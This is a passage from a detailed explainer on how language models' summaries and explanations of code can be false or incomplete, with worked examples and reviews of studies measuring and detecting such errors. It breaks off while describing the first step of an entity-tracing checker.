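# Faithfulness errors in language models' summaries and explanations of code

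## What it means for a description of code to be faithful

Code summarization is the task of describing source code in ordinary language. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), Haque, Eberhart and colleagues define a summary as a brief description that helps a programmer understand what a section of code does, and why it exists, without reading the code. For decades programmers wrote these descriptions by hand, mostly as comments above a function, and often wrote them badly for lack of time. Large language models can now produce a fluent paragraph from a prompt little longer than "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", the instruction Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues used in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026). A line-by-line description is usually called an explanation. The same models also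 write messages to accompany changes in a program, and descriptions of commands that a person must approve before a computer runs them.

Some of the summaries and explanations that language models write for code are wrong. Readers are in a poor position to notice the errors, because a summary is meant to save them from reading the code.

A description of code is faithful if it states nothing false about the code and omits no effect that its reader needs to know. Behavior is what the code does when it runs, and intent is what its author wrote it to do. A side effect is any change the code makes besides returning a value, such as a change to a file, a setting, a shared variable or another machine on the network. An identifier is a name a programmer chose for a function, parameter or variable. Identifiers do not determine behavior, so renaming them all consistently does not change how the program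 runs.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, treat source code as having two channels, a structure that determines the program's behavior and names that convey its intent to human readers. In well-named code without bugs the two agree, and a description based on either will be right. In other code, the names may suggest behavior that the structure doesn't produce. Khatib and colleagues observe that models often confidently describe what code looks as if it should do while missing the details of what it actually does.

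### A function that does more than its name

Consider an invented function in the programming language Python:

```python
def load_config(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        settings = json.load(f)
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        json.dump(DEFAULTS, f)
    if os.path.exists(path + ".bak"):
        os.remove(path + ".bak")
    return settings
```

The function reads a settings file into memory. It then opens the same file for writing, which erases the contents, and writes a list of default values to it. If a backup copy exists, the function deletes it. Finally, it returns the settings it read at the start to the code that called it. The user's settings now exist only in the running program's memory and are lost when the program stops.

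Here are three descriptions that a model might plausibly give:

- "Loads the configuration from the given file and returns it."
- "Loads the configuration file, checks that all required settings are present, and returns the settings."
- "Reads the settings file and returns its contents, after overwriting the file with default settings and deleting any backup copy."

The description that only follows the function's name is accurate, but it leaves out both side effects, which are what a person would most want to know before running the function on a real settings file. Someone could have written it after reading only the `def` line.

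The description that mentions a check for required settings makes a false claim. The function has no such check and accepts a file containing only an empty pair of braces. The claim sounds right because many functions that load configurations do check for required settings. A programmer who believes it may leave out a check of their own. This description also has the same two omissions as the name-only description, so a single sentence can both make a false claim and leave out information.

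The description that mentions the overwriting and the deletion is faithful, at least for someone deciding whether to run the function. It still omits that the file must be in JSON format and that a malformed file stops the function with an error before anything is lost. A programmer writing code that calls `load_config` would need to know about that error, so the description might be incomplete for them. Unlike falsehood, which depends only on the code and the claim, omission also depends on who is reading and why. Researchers who count omissions therefore have to decide beforehand which facts matter.

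None of the three descriptions shows what the programmer intended. The programmer may have wanted to reset the file at every start, or may have meant to fill gaps in the user's settings with defaults and written the wrong variable into the file, in which case the overwriting is a bug. The code alone doesn't show which is true, so a model that supplies a purpose is guessing, even if the guess is sensible.

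Functions like this occur in real code. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs*, by Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, uses an earlier catalogue of 17 kinds of mismatch between a piece of code and its name or documentation. One group is methods (functions that belong to a class) that "do more than they say", such as a method whose name begins with "get" but which does other, undocumented things besides fetching a value. Other groups cover methods that do less than their names suggest, or the opposite. It is unclear how much such names harm human programmers. In the study's statistical analysis, developers were 29% more likely to introduce a bug when they first used an affected method, but a manual reading of cases in the same study found no such influence. For language models, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026)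 reports that all the models it tested relied excessively on names.

### Statements the code contradicts and statements it does not support

Papers often call a false statement in a generated text a hallucination, and many divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The division comes from a study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators compared one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them. The study called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article, as when a model described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor although the article mentioned him as a likely candidate for mayor of London. A hallucination was extrinsic if it added material that was not in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician named Zac Goldsmith.

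*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) draws the distinction slightly differently. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination as one that cannot be verified from it. If an article reports that an Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary saying that the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, is extrinsic, though it might be true. The two definitions can classify the same error differently. The article about the London election neither supported nor contradicted the claim that Khan had once been mayor, so the error looks extrinsic under the survey's definition.

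In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) applied the survey's convention to code. One of their examples is a Java method named `getJobID`, which takes the name of a job and returns −1. The model's summary said that the method connects to a database and tries to look up the job there. Nothing in the method involves a database, so the error is extrinsic. The model seems to have based its summary on the method's name. The invented check in the description of `load_config` is also an extrinsic error. If the model had written that the function "restores the settings file from its backup", the error would be intrinsic, because the function does handle a settings file and a backup but does something else with them.

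The boundary matters less for code than for news. An unsupported sentence in a news summary may still be true, though Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous. If the reader can see all of a function and no line performs a check, the claim that the function performs one is false, whichever label it gets. Uncertainty remains when the code calls other code that is out of view. If `load_config` passed the settings to a function `prepare` in another file, the claim about required settings might be correct, but nobody could tell from the excerpt. Maharaj and colleagues report that almost all of their annotators found such cases ambiguous.

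This scheme does not count omissions as errors. *ETF* had annotators judge whether a summary described the named parts of the code correctly, and they did not focus on completeness. By that standard, the name-only description of `load_config` has no errors.

To detect an omission, a researcher must know which fact to look for. Khatib and colleagues ensure this by making a mutation, a small deliberate edit that changes a program's behavior, and asking whether a person could identify the edit by comparing the model's summaries of the two versions. Two of their examples come from one short function, `find`. In one, the edit reversed a comparison, but the model still described the original comparison, so the summary was false. In the other, the edit removed the value that the function should return. Neither version's summary mentioned that value, so neither contained a false statement, but comparing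 them could not reveal the edit. A miss rate is the share of cases in which a description fails to reveal a given fact. It can include both kinds of failure, so a reader who wants to know how often models write falsehoods must check whether the researchers counted them separately.

### How models learned to write summaries

Before neural networks, programs that summarized code mostly filled in templates, using hand-written rules to recognize patterns in the code and copy words from it into prepared sentences. Haque and colleagues date the shift to neural models to around 2016. That year, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues presented what they described as the first completely data-driven approach in *Summarizing Source Code using a Neural Attention Model*. They paired the titles of questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, with the code in the accepted answers.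 After discarding titles unrelated to the code, they kept 66,015 pairs for C# and 32,337 for the database language SQL.

Their model, CODE-NN, wrote a summary one word at a time. For every possible next word it computed a probability, given the code and the words already written, and the probability of a whole summary *n* for a piece of code *c* was the product of these:

p(n | c) = p(n₁ | c) × p(n₂ | n₁, c) × p(n₃ | n₁, n₂, c) × …

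Training adjusted the model to make the titles people had written as probable as possible. No step in training tested whether a sentence was true of the code.

Suppose the training data contain a thousand functions whose names begin with "load", and nearly all the human comments on them read "Loads the … from …". A model trained on these data will find the name-only description of `load_config` very probable and a description that mentions deleting a backup very improbable, even if `load_config` is the one function that deletes a backup. If comments on configuration loaders often mention a check of the settings, that phrase becomes more probable too. Maynez and colleagues write of text summarizers that training of this kind "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". It can still favour faithful descriptions where human comments depend on details of the code, because a model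 that picks up those details predicts the comments better. Training favours plausible wording over accurate wording most strongly where the code does something unusual for its name.

The human comments were themselves an imperfect standard. In *CodeSum*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2017) treated summarization as translation from a programming language into English and assembled 588,108 pairs, each a Java method with the first sentence of its documentation. Such sentences can be out of date or presuppose things that are not in the method. Haque and colleagues later asked thirty professional programmers to rate summaries of 210 Java methods from a similar collection, some written by people and some by a simple neural model. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement that a summary was accurate) to 4 (strong disagreement), the generated summaries did better, averaging 2.64 against 3.05 for the human ones.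 The human summaries did better on completeness, averaging 2.47 against 2.85. Like the name-only description discussed earlier, the model's summaries tended to rephrase the method's name. For `buildSpatialQueryString`, the model produced "build a query from the given string", while the human author had named the special syntax that the query used. Raters judged the generated sentence more accurate but less complete.

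Some early papers used the term "code summarization" for a narrower task, predicting a method's name from its body. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, examined two well-known models for that task, code2vec and code2seq. They found that a method could almost always be cut down to one or two statements without changing the name the model predicted. In one example, code2vec correctly named a function that computes factorials, but failed when the two sides of a multiplication were swapped, which doesn't change the result. These results come from small, older models. Today's language models are first trained to predict the next word on vastly more text, then trained further on judgments of their answers, so neither the error rates nor the diagnosis carries over to them without new tests.

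### Why shared words are a poor measure of truth

Researchers could not read all the output for hundreds of thousands of examples, so they borrowed a method from machine translation and counted the words that a generated summary shared with a human-written reference. These scores are called overlap metrics. Hu and colleagues even reported one of them, BLEU, as "accuracy".

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it calculates the share of n-grams in the generated summary that also occur in the reference. It usually combines the four shares with a geometric mean and lowers the result if the summary is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text.

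Take a function that returns true when a list has something in it, with the reference "returns true if the list is not empty". A model writes "returns true if the list is empty". All seven of its words recur among the eight of the reference, and so do five of its six two-word runs, four of its five three-word runs and three of its four four-word runs. The geometric mean is 0.84, and the deduction for length brings it to 0.73. The meaning is the reverse of the truth. A correct paraphrase does far worse:

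| Generated summary | True of the code | Words found in the reference | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns true if the list is empty | no | 7 of 7 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| checks whether the list has at least one element | yes | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0.24 |

The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, though some versions of BLEU are less strict. METEOR, a third metric, also matches word stems and synonyms, which helps with paraphrases but not with a missing "not". Haque and colleagues give a similar example, in which plain word overlap penalizes replacing "delete" with "remove" as much as replacing it with "add", although only "add" ruins the summary.

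To allow for paraphrase, Iyer and colleagues collected two extra human titles for each of 200 test snippets. In one of their examples, the code reports whether a word is absent from a text. One human description reads "Return if the input doesn't contain a particular word in it", and another reads "Lookup a substring in a string using regex". The two share hardly any words, and the second omits the negation. A model scored against the second would not be penalized for omitting it too.

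These examples show what overlap metrics can get wrong, but how well BLEU tracks accuracy over many real summaries has to be measured. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) still listed BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L as the typical automatic methods, and examined using a language model as the judge. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) proposed SIDE, a metric that compares a summary with the code and ignores the human reference.

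Automatic checkers that look for false statements also make errors, which researchers measure with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the share of all false statements that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. For example, if a collection contains ten false statements and a checker flags eight statements, six of which are false, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

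## Counting false statements in 540 generated Java comments

Researchers can check a few hundred summaries by hand, marking each one right or wrong against the code, but they can't do this for hundreds of thousands. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early count of this kind. The researchers had Codex, a programming model from OpenAI, explain four short Python programs step by step, five times each, and then reviewed the 20 explanations together. They judged 117 of the 174 lines correct, or 67.2%. They marked strictly, counting "less than or equal to" as wrong where the code had "less than". Many errors were cruder. Codex often explained `speed > 100` as "if speed is less than 100". The sample was also effectively smaller than 174 lines, because the same mistakes came back in every explanation of two of the programs,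 while the five explanations of a currency converter had no mistakes.

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) reported the first clear base rate, the share of generated comments that are wrong before any filtering, in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They had three models write 540 comments on Java methods and checked every comment by hand. They counted a comment as inaccurate if any sentence or phrase in it falsely described the behavior or intent of the code. The few earlier studies of accuracy had asked people to grade it on a scale. Kang and colleagues object that it is unclear what an average grade of 3.41 means, whereas anyone can understand that a fifth of the comments contain a factual error.

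### How the study produced and labelled the comments

The methods came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. Kang and colleagues considered only public methods, which code elsewhere can call, in files that developers had changed to fix one of the bugs. They reasoned that such files are more likely to hold important functionality. From these methods they chose the 180 with the longest human-written comments. Long comments gave the person labelling a detailed reference and suggested that the developers had thought the methods worth explaining.

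StarCoder (an open model), GPT-3 and GPT-4 then each wrote a comment for every method. The study gives the GPT-3 version as gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The models received each method without its original comment or the code that the method calls. The prompt, printed in *Supplementary Material for "Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments"* (2024), included one worked example and told the model to maximize its coverage of the code, so that the comment explained each piece of functionality.

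Kang compared each comment with the developers' own comment, with the method, and with the methods it called. He recorded whether any statement was inaccurate and whether the judgment was unambiguous, since some methods required specialist knowledge. Milliken independently labelled a subset, and the two discussed the results. Kang's labels matched the final ones in 87% of the cases they examined, but this is somewhat weaker evidence of his accuracy because he helped settle the final labels. Labelling mistakes may still run in both directions and partly cancel out in the totals.

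At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4's rate as 18%, or about 32 of 180 comments. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 24% around that figure. Ambiguous cases add to the uncertainty, since Kang could label only 141 of GPT-3's 180 comments unambiguously.

People who grade summaries rate the same family of models much more highly. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), nine people with degrees in computing rated summaries of long Java and Python functions, with three raters for each summary. On the Java functions, GPT-4-turbo's summaries averaged 4.68 out of 5 for content adequacy, while the original developers' summaries averaged 2.97. The functions and the model version differ from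 those in the 540-comment study, so the two results do not contradict each other. They might not conflict even on identical material, because a summary with nine true statements and one false one can deserve a high grade and still mislead a programmer who relies on the false one.

### Four kinds of error

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's inaccurate comments into four types, which they put in order of increasing severity.

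**False intent.** One method sets how a program compresses the files in a 7z archive. According to GPT-3's comment, the caller could choose any option in a list called `SevenZMethod`, but the developers' comment limits the choice to four of them. Neither the method nor its class shows this restriction, so the model could have avoided the error only by not saying which options are allowed.

One type of error is a reference to something that does not exist. For a method named `getOptions`, GPT-3 wrote that the returned list contains every option added with the `addOption` method, but the relevant classes have no such method. The guess is reasonable given the name `getOptions`, but it sends the reader looking for missing code.

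**Missing context.** Another method returns an object of type `Node`. GPT-3 wrote that this object includes its start and end locations in the source code, but the definition of `Node`, which is elsewhere in the project, has no fields for locations. To rule out this error, a tool might have to give the model the whole definition of `Node`, and perhaps those of other classes whose methods the code calls.

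**Misdescribed visible code.** The remaining type is harder to excuse. A method that computes values for the Gamma distribution, a probability distribution with a "shape parameter" `a`, contains these lines:

```java
if ( (a <= 0.0) ) { ret = Double.NaN; }
...
return ret;
```

If `a` is zero or negative, the method returns NaN, the special value for "not a number". GPT-3 correctly identified `a` as the shape parameter, but wrote that the method throws a `MathException` when `a` is not positive. An exception interrupts a program unless the programmer has written code to catch it, whereas NaN lets the program continue, and most calculations that use it also produce NaN. A programmer who believed the comment would write code to catch an exception that the method would not throw for this input, and might notice the bad input only when the final results made no sense.

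Missing context and misdescribed code were the more common types of error. Two further comments did not fit any type because GPT-3 had described the worked example in the prompt instead of the target method.

### How the choice of methods affects the rates

The share of comments with a false statement depends on how many statements each comment contains. If every comment makes ten statements, each with the same independent chance of being false, an error rate of 2.2% per statement is enough to put at least one false statement in a fifth of the comments, and a rate of 6.7% is enough to put one in half of them. Methods with long human comments probably need more explaining than most, and the prompt also asked for full coverage. A model that writes one sentence about a simple method should produce a false statement less often than these figures suggest, but it will also leave more out, and the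 study did not count omissions.

The selection may also have made the task easier in one respect, because the Defects4J projects are public and widely used. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT models may have learned the code in training. If so, the training data may also have included the developers' comments, and the error rate on a company's private code could be higher, though the paper has no data on this.

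Showing each method on its own matters most for the missing-context errors. A programming tool that could open the file defining `Node` might avoid that mistake, so part of the measured error rate is due to the set-up rather than the model. Kang and colleagues doubt that more context would fix these errors, since a model that misdescribes ten visible lines may also misdescribe a thousand, but they did not test this. Their doubt is reasonable. The missing code also does not fully account for the mistake, because GPT-3 could have written only that the method returns a `Node`. Instead, it added a specific claim that readers had no way to tell from the claims supported by the code.

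The rates are from 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Most evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers alter the code and check whether the summary changes.

### Nine checkers that did not find the errors

An error rate of a fifth or a third would matter less if software could pick out the inaccurate comments. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing methods on the 141 GPT-3 comments with unambiguous labels. They tested whether each method's scores differed between accurate and inaccurate comments, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, and a correlation coefficient suited to yes-or-no labels. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the scores were unrelated to accuracy. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

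| Checker | How it works | p, t-test | p, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocChecker | Trained to spot comments that do not fit the code | 0.735 | 0.738 |
| Deep-JIT | Trained mainly to spot comments that a code change has made obsolete | 0.207 | 0.246 |
| GPT-3, asked directly | States whether comment and code are inconsistent | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| GPT-3, with reasoning | Same question, with reasoning before the answer | 0.168 | 0.156 |
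| BLEU | Counts word runs shared with the human comment | 0.385 | 0.405 |
| SentenceBERT | Estimates similarity of meaning to the human comment | 0.177 | 0.163 |
| CodeT5 | Estimates similarity between the comment and the code | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| CodeBERT | Estimates similarity between the comment and the code | 0.254 | 0.275 |
| CID | Built to detect wrong chatbot answers about software | 0.747 | 0.748 |

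None of them is close to significant, though some of these methods may still have a weak relation to accuracy that a larger sample would confirm. With 141 comments, a correlation must reach about 0.17 to be significant, and the lowest p-value in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. A correlation that weak would be of little use to someone deciding which comments to delete.

The result for BLEU and SentenceBERT seems to conflict with that of Haque and colleagues, who found a correlation of about 0.45 between BLEU and human ratings of accuracy, and a markedly higher one for SentenceBERT. A correlation of 0.45 would have shown up clearly in 141 comments, so sample size does not explain the difference. The two studies measured different things: Haque and colleagues' raters graded short summaries, many of them from a simple neural model. A summary that misses the point of a method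 will differ from the human one in most of its words. GPT-3's comments were long and nearly always on topic, so one wrong detail would hardly change their similarity to the human comment. Word overlap may be a passable way to find summaries that are about the wrong thing, but on this evidence it can't find a wrong detail in an otherwise good one. An earlier experiment cited in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* also found no correlation between BLEU or ROUGE scores and how well participants understood the code.

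The two rows in which GPT-3 acts as the checker are perhaps the most discouraging, since asking the model to look again is the easiest safeguard. GPT-3 was checking its own comments, and whatever led it to misread the code the first time may do so again. But a newer model has also done poorly at checking human-written documentation. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) collected 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected a false statement in the documentation, and paired each faulty version with its correction. They asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check the documentation using four different prompts. Between 53% and 59% of the descriptions it flagged were faulty, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random. The model flagged 67% of the faulty versions and 58% of the correct ones when asked whether a method and its documentation were consistent,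 but 54% and 42% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. Supplying the rest of the class improved precision only slightly, and the model caught fewer of the faulty versions.

DocChecker did no better. When Kiecker and colleagues gave it the documentation line by line, it flagged 96% of the faulty versions and 97% of the correct ones, and whenever it flagged a faulty version, it also flagged the corrected one. The researchers suspect that such models pick up unrelated patterns in their training data. A widely used training set takes its examples of inconsistency from any change that edited only the documentation, including spelling corrections.

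Larger models are better at grading summaries. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's scores for summary content agreed moderately well with human scores, at 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 reached 0.18 and 0.17. The study also had the models judge whether a function did what a written description asked for, a similar comparison in which the code is checked instead of the summary. GPT-4-turbo judged half of the wrong functions to be correct. A model can apparently tell a good summary from a poor one fairly well and still miss a particular mismatch between text and code.

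### Testing a comment by running the code

Kang and colleagues' own proposal, which they call document testing, relies on running the code. A comment on a method makes predictions about what will happen when a program calls it, and a test can check some of them. They used GPT-3 to write the tests, so that the same model produced the comment and helped to check it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The software collects what a test writer needs: the method's signature (its name, parameters and return type), the name of its class, the code that creates objects of that class, and existing tests that use the class or the method. It withholds the body of the method, because GPT-3 might otherwise base its tests on the code and not on the comment.
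2. GPT-3 lists the testable properties in the comment, each in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", together with the passage that supports it.
3. GPT-3 writes three tests for each property.
4. The software adds each test to the most similar file of existing tests and runs it. It ignores tests that do not compile.
5. The software counts the passes and failures and turns them into a score for the comment.

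One success involved `getValue`, a method that looks up a value in a table by row and column. GPT-3's comment was mostly right, but it said that the method returns `null`, Java's marker for "no object", if it does not recognize the column. GPT-3 used this statement to write a test that looked up a column called "UnknownCol" and expected `null`. The test failed because the method threw an `UnknownKeyException` instead. This failure shows a developer which statement is false and demonstrates that it is false, which none of the similarity scores can do.

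The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Neither has to be near 0 or 1. The method assumes only that p₁ is larger than p₂, so it can tolerate a model that writes some bad tests. If each test counts as independent evidence, the odds that a comment is accurate are:

odds after testing = odds before × (p₁/p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^failures

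Taking logarithms, dropping the starting odds (which are the same for every comment) and dividing by log(p₁/p₂) leaves a simple score:

score = passes − w × failures, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂)

The paper prints the fraction for w upside down, but this does not affect its experiments because Kang and colleagues tried a range of values for w directly. If 80% of tests passed for accurate comments and 60% for inaccurate ones, for example, w would be about 2.4, and one failure would cancel out between two and three passes. In the experiments, the score worked best with w above 10. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on the number of failures, and passes only break ties. Kang and colleagues attribute this to their labels, which count a comment with nine true statements and one false one as inaccurate, however many tests the true statements pass.

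#### Results and noise

Tests derived from accurate comments passed more often than tests derived from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002), and the gap was wider for comments that misdescribed behavior (p < 0.0001). The basic assumption therefore holds, and document testing found a modest signal where nine other methods had found none. Kang and colleagues measure this signal with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Document testing reached 0.67 on GPT-3's comments and 0.63 on StarCoder's. CodeBERT had done fairly well on GPT-3's comments but scored 0.35 on StarCoder's, worse than guessing. Kang and colleagues think its earlier result was an accident, and the lower score supports their view.

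Kang and colleagues also report that rejecting every comment below a certain score would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and keep 72% of the accurate ones. If 100 of 300 comments were inaccurate, this cut-off would remove 46 inaccurate comments and 56 accurate ones. Of the remaining 198, 54 would still be inaccurate. The error rate would therefore fall from 33% to 27%, a small gain for losing a third of the comments. The individual failing tests may be more useful than the score, since a person can look at one and check whether it reveals an inaccuracy.

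Many tests fail for reasons unrelated to the comment. In one case, nearly all the tests failed because they relied on a data file that did not exist, although the comment was correct. In another, the comment described a method as "deprecated", meaning that developers should stop using it because a later version may remove it. GPT-3 added the false claim that a deprecated method has no effect, which is the same kind of error the tests were meant to detect in the comments. It then wrote a test for that claim, and the test failed because the method still worked.

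Kiecker and colleagues try to reduce this noise by having the model write a fresh version of the method, as well as tests, from the documentation. A failing test counts only if the fresh version passes it, and the tool discards the whole case if the fresh version fails any test that the original passed. On the paired Java methods, failing tests alone gave 41 true alarms and 27 false ones. With the extra checks, there were 15 true alarms and 2 false ones. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.88, but recall dropped from 0.59 to 0.21, so the tool missed nearly four out of five faulty descriptions. Precision also depends on how common errors are, and it fell to 0.39 when only a tenth of the descriptions were faulty. The tool found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in real projects, ten of which have since been fixed. Other researchers have used tests to check what coding agents claim about their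 own patches.

#### Errors that tests cannot reach

Tests can check a comment against the code's behavior, but not against the developers' intent. They also miss most false references, because a test that called the invented `addOption` method would not compile, and the procedure ignores tests that do not compile. Kang and colleagues therefore left both types of error out of their main analysis, so the value of 0.67 applies only to comments that misdescribe behavior. Document testing can catch a smaller share of all inaccurate comments.

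It can also detect almost no omissions, because every test starts from something in the comment. For example, `load_config` is described as a function that loads the configuration from a file and returns it. A test based on this description would create a settings file, call the function and compare the result with the file's original contents. It would pass even though the function had overwritten the file. Tests could start from the code instead. *METAMON* (2025) uses a conventional test generator to record what a program currently does, then has a language model judge whether the recorded behavior fits the documentation. The model still has to decide whether an effect that the documentation does not mention counts as a mismatch.

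Tests reveal an omission when it leads the test writer to expect the wrong result. In RustQuant, a library for financial calculations, the documentation of the function `set_value` explained that it sets a value but not what it returns. The model that Kiecker and colleagues used wrote tests that expected the new value. The function actually returns the difference between the new value and the old one, so the tests failed. They would have passed if they had not checked the returned value.

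## Checking a summary against the code claim by claim

Most of the checkers that Kang and colleagues tried gave one score to a whole comment, and one wrong detail in a long, mostly correct comment barely changed that score. Checking claim by claim instead means splitting the summary into statements, finding the code each one describes, and comparing the two. This gives an error rate per claim as well as per summary. It can also direct a programmer to the false sentence, which is more useful than a warning about the whole text.

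Maharaj and colleagues checked summaries of Java code claim by claim. They built a dataset, CodeSumEval, to measure how often models' claims are wrong, and a checker, the Entity Tracing Framework, to find the wrong claims automatically. An entity is anything in the code that a summary can name, such as a class, variable, function, library or data type.

### The error rate per description

The code came from CodeXGLUE, a public collection that includes Java methods from open-source projects. Seven open models summarized 600 snippets. The models were two sizes each of IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama 3 and Meta's CodeLlama, plus the smallest Mistral. The prompt asked for the method's inputs and outputs, its "business purpose" and a detailed functional summary. Code seldom shows its business purpose, so asking for it encouraged some guessing.

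Checking the results took far longer than producing them. Annotators needed half an hour or more per summary, often because they had to look up documentation online, and the researchers kept only about a tenth of the material, which left 411 summaries (the paper gives 441 in one place). Eight annotators, all experienced in Java, looked at each entity together with the sentences that mentioned it and marked the description correct, incorrect, or irrelevant if the sentence mentioned the entity without describing it.

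Two groups independently labelled 4,354 of the descriptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement would have been higher but less informative, because nine in ten labels were "correct" and even careless annotators would have agreed most of the time.

| Unit | Number | Containing an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of an entity | 9,933 | 303 | 3.05% |
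| Whole summaries | 411 | 130 | 31.63% |

A summary counts as faulty in this table if it describes at least one entity incorrectly. Omissions do not count as errors in either row. The share of faulty summaries is close to the one-third that Kang and colleagues found for GPT-3, but the models, methods and labelling rules all differed, so the match is partly luck.

### Why errors bunch together

Both percentages describe the same summaries, and a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of how reliable the models are. Dividing 9,933 descriptions by 411 summaries gives about 24 descriptions per summary. If each had the same independent chance of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error would be:

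1 − (1 − 0.0305)²⁴ ≈ 0.52

Using 24.2 descriptions, rather than rounding down to 24, gives 0.53, or about 217 faulty summaries. But the annotators found 130, so the errors are clustered, with an average of 2.3 in each faulty summary.

Some of the bunching comes from how errors are counted. A false sentence that names three variables can produce three incorrect labels. Maharaj and colleagues also report that the models' summaries contained only about seven to ten code entities on average, which suggests that many of the 24 labels concern the same entity in different sentences. Summaries also differ in length, and a long one with several errors still counts as only one faulty summary. The rest of the bunching is probably real, because a model that misreads a method's central condition will also misdescribe whatever depends on it, and some methods are harder than others.

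The independence formula is also inaccurate in reverse. Applied to the 31.63% of summaries that were faulty, it gives an error rate of 1.6% per description, about half the true figure. The earlier estimate for GPT-4 also assumed that errors are independent. It was that a fifth of comments would contain a false statement if 2.2% of statements were false. If GPT-4's errors cluster as these do, the true rate per statement was higher than 2.2%.

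Errors cluster in certain summaries, so a reader who finds one mistake has reason to distrust the rest of that summary. About 3% of descriptions are wrong across the whole dataset, compared with closer to 10% in the summaries that contain errors, assuming those summaries are of average length.

### What the annotators thought went wrong

After labelling the errors, the annotators assigned each one to a suspected cause. They attributed slightly more than half to the code's complexity and a smaller but substantial share to missing knowledge. The other two causes were misleading names and misleading natural language in the code, such as old comments.

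The `getJobID` method, which returns −1 for any job, is the clearest case of a misleading name. Granite-20B's summary described a database connection and a variable that stores a "jobStatus", neither of which is in the method.

The method `getString`, which fetches a value from the result of a database query, provides an example of missing knowledge. Its first line declares that it may throw an `SQLException`. Granite-20B wrote that the method first checks whether the result object is null and throws an `SQLException` if it is. The method has no such check, and a null object would cause a different exception. The model apparently took the exception from the declaration and made up a condition for it.

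In the natural-language example, the method reads a list of properties from a string, using a pattern that accepts words followed by semicolons. Just above that pattern is another one, commented out, that accepts pairs such as `name=value;`. Llama3-70B described the input as a list of name-value pairs, as if the commented-out pattern were still in use.

The complexity example is less convincing. A method borrows a database connection from a shared pool. If the operation fails with a particular exception, the method sets a variable named `success` to false and, if the connection isn't null, returns it through `returnBrokenResource`. CodeLlama-7B wrote that the method calls `returnBrokenResource` if `success` is false. This names the wrong condition, since the code checks whether the connection is null. But the summary describes the behavior almost correctly, because `success` becomes false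 only on the path that leads to that call, so a programmer who believed it would rarely make a mistake as a result.

Another of the errors counts as one only on a strict reading. A method named `int16` adds a column of type `ColumnInt16` to a table, and Llama3-70B described this as adding a column "of data type int16". Maharaj and colleagues object that Java has no `int16` type, though several other languages do, and that a beginner might go looking for one. A beginner could, but the sentence might also mean that the column holds 16-bit integers, which it does. The 303 descriptions counted as incorrect include some like this and some like the invented database, but the total doesn't show how many there are of each.

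The share of errors attributed to each cause is weaker evidence than the error counts. An annotator can see that a description is wrong by comparing it with the code, but can only guess why a model wrote it. If a method is long and has a misleading name, the error could be attributed to either its length or its name. Testing the influence of names requires changing them while leaving the rest of the code alone, as other researchers have done.

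### Tracing names from the summary to the code

The Entity Tracing Framework imitates a careful reader who goes through a summary, looks up each name in the code and asks whether the summary describes it properly. It has five steps:

1. A conventional parser breaks the Java code into a tree and lists every entity with its type. This step involves no language model, so it can't invent anything.
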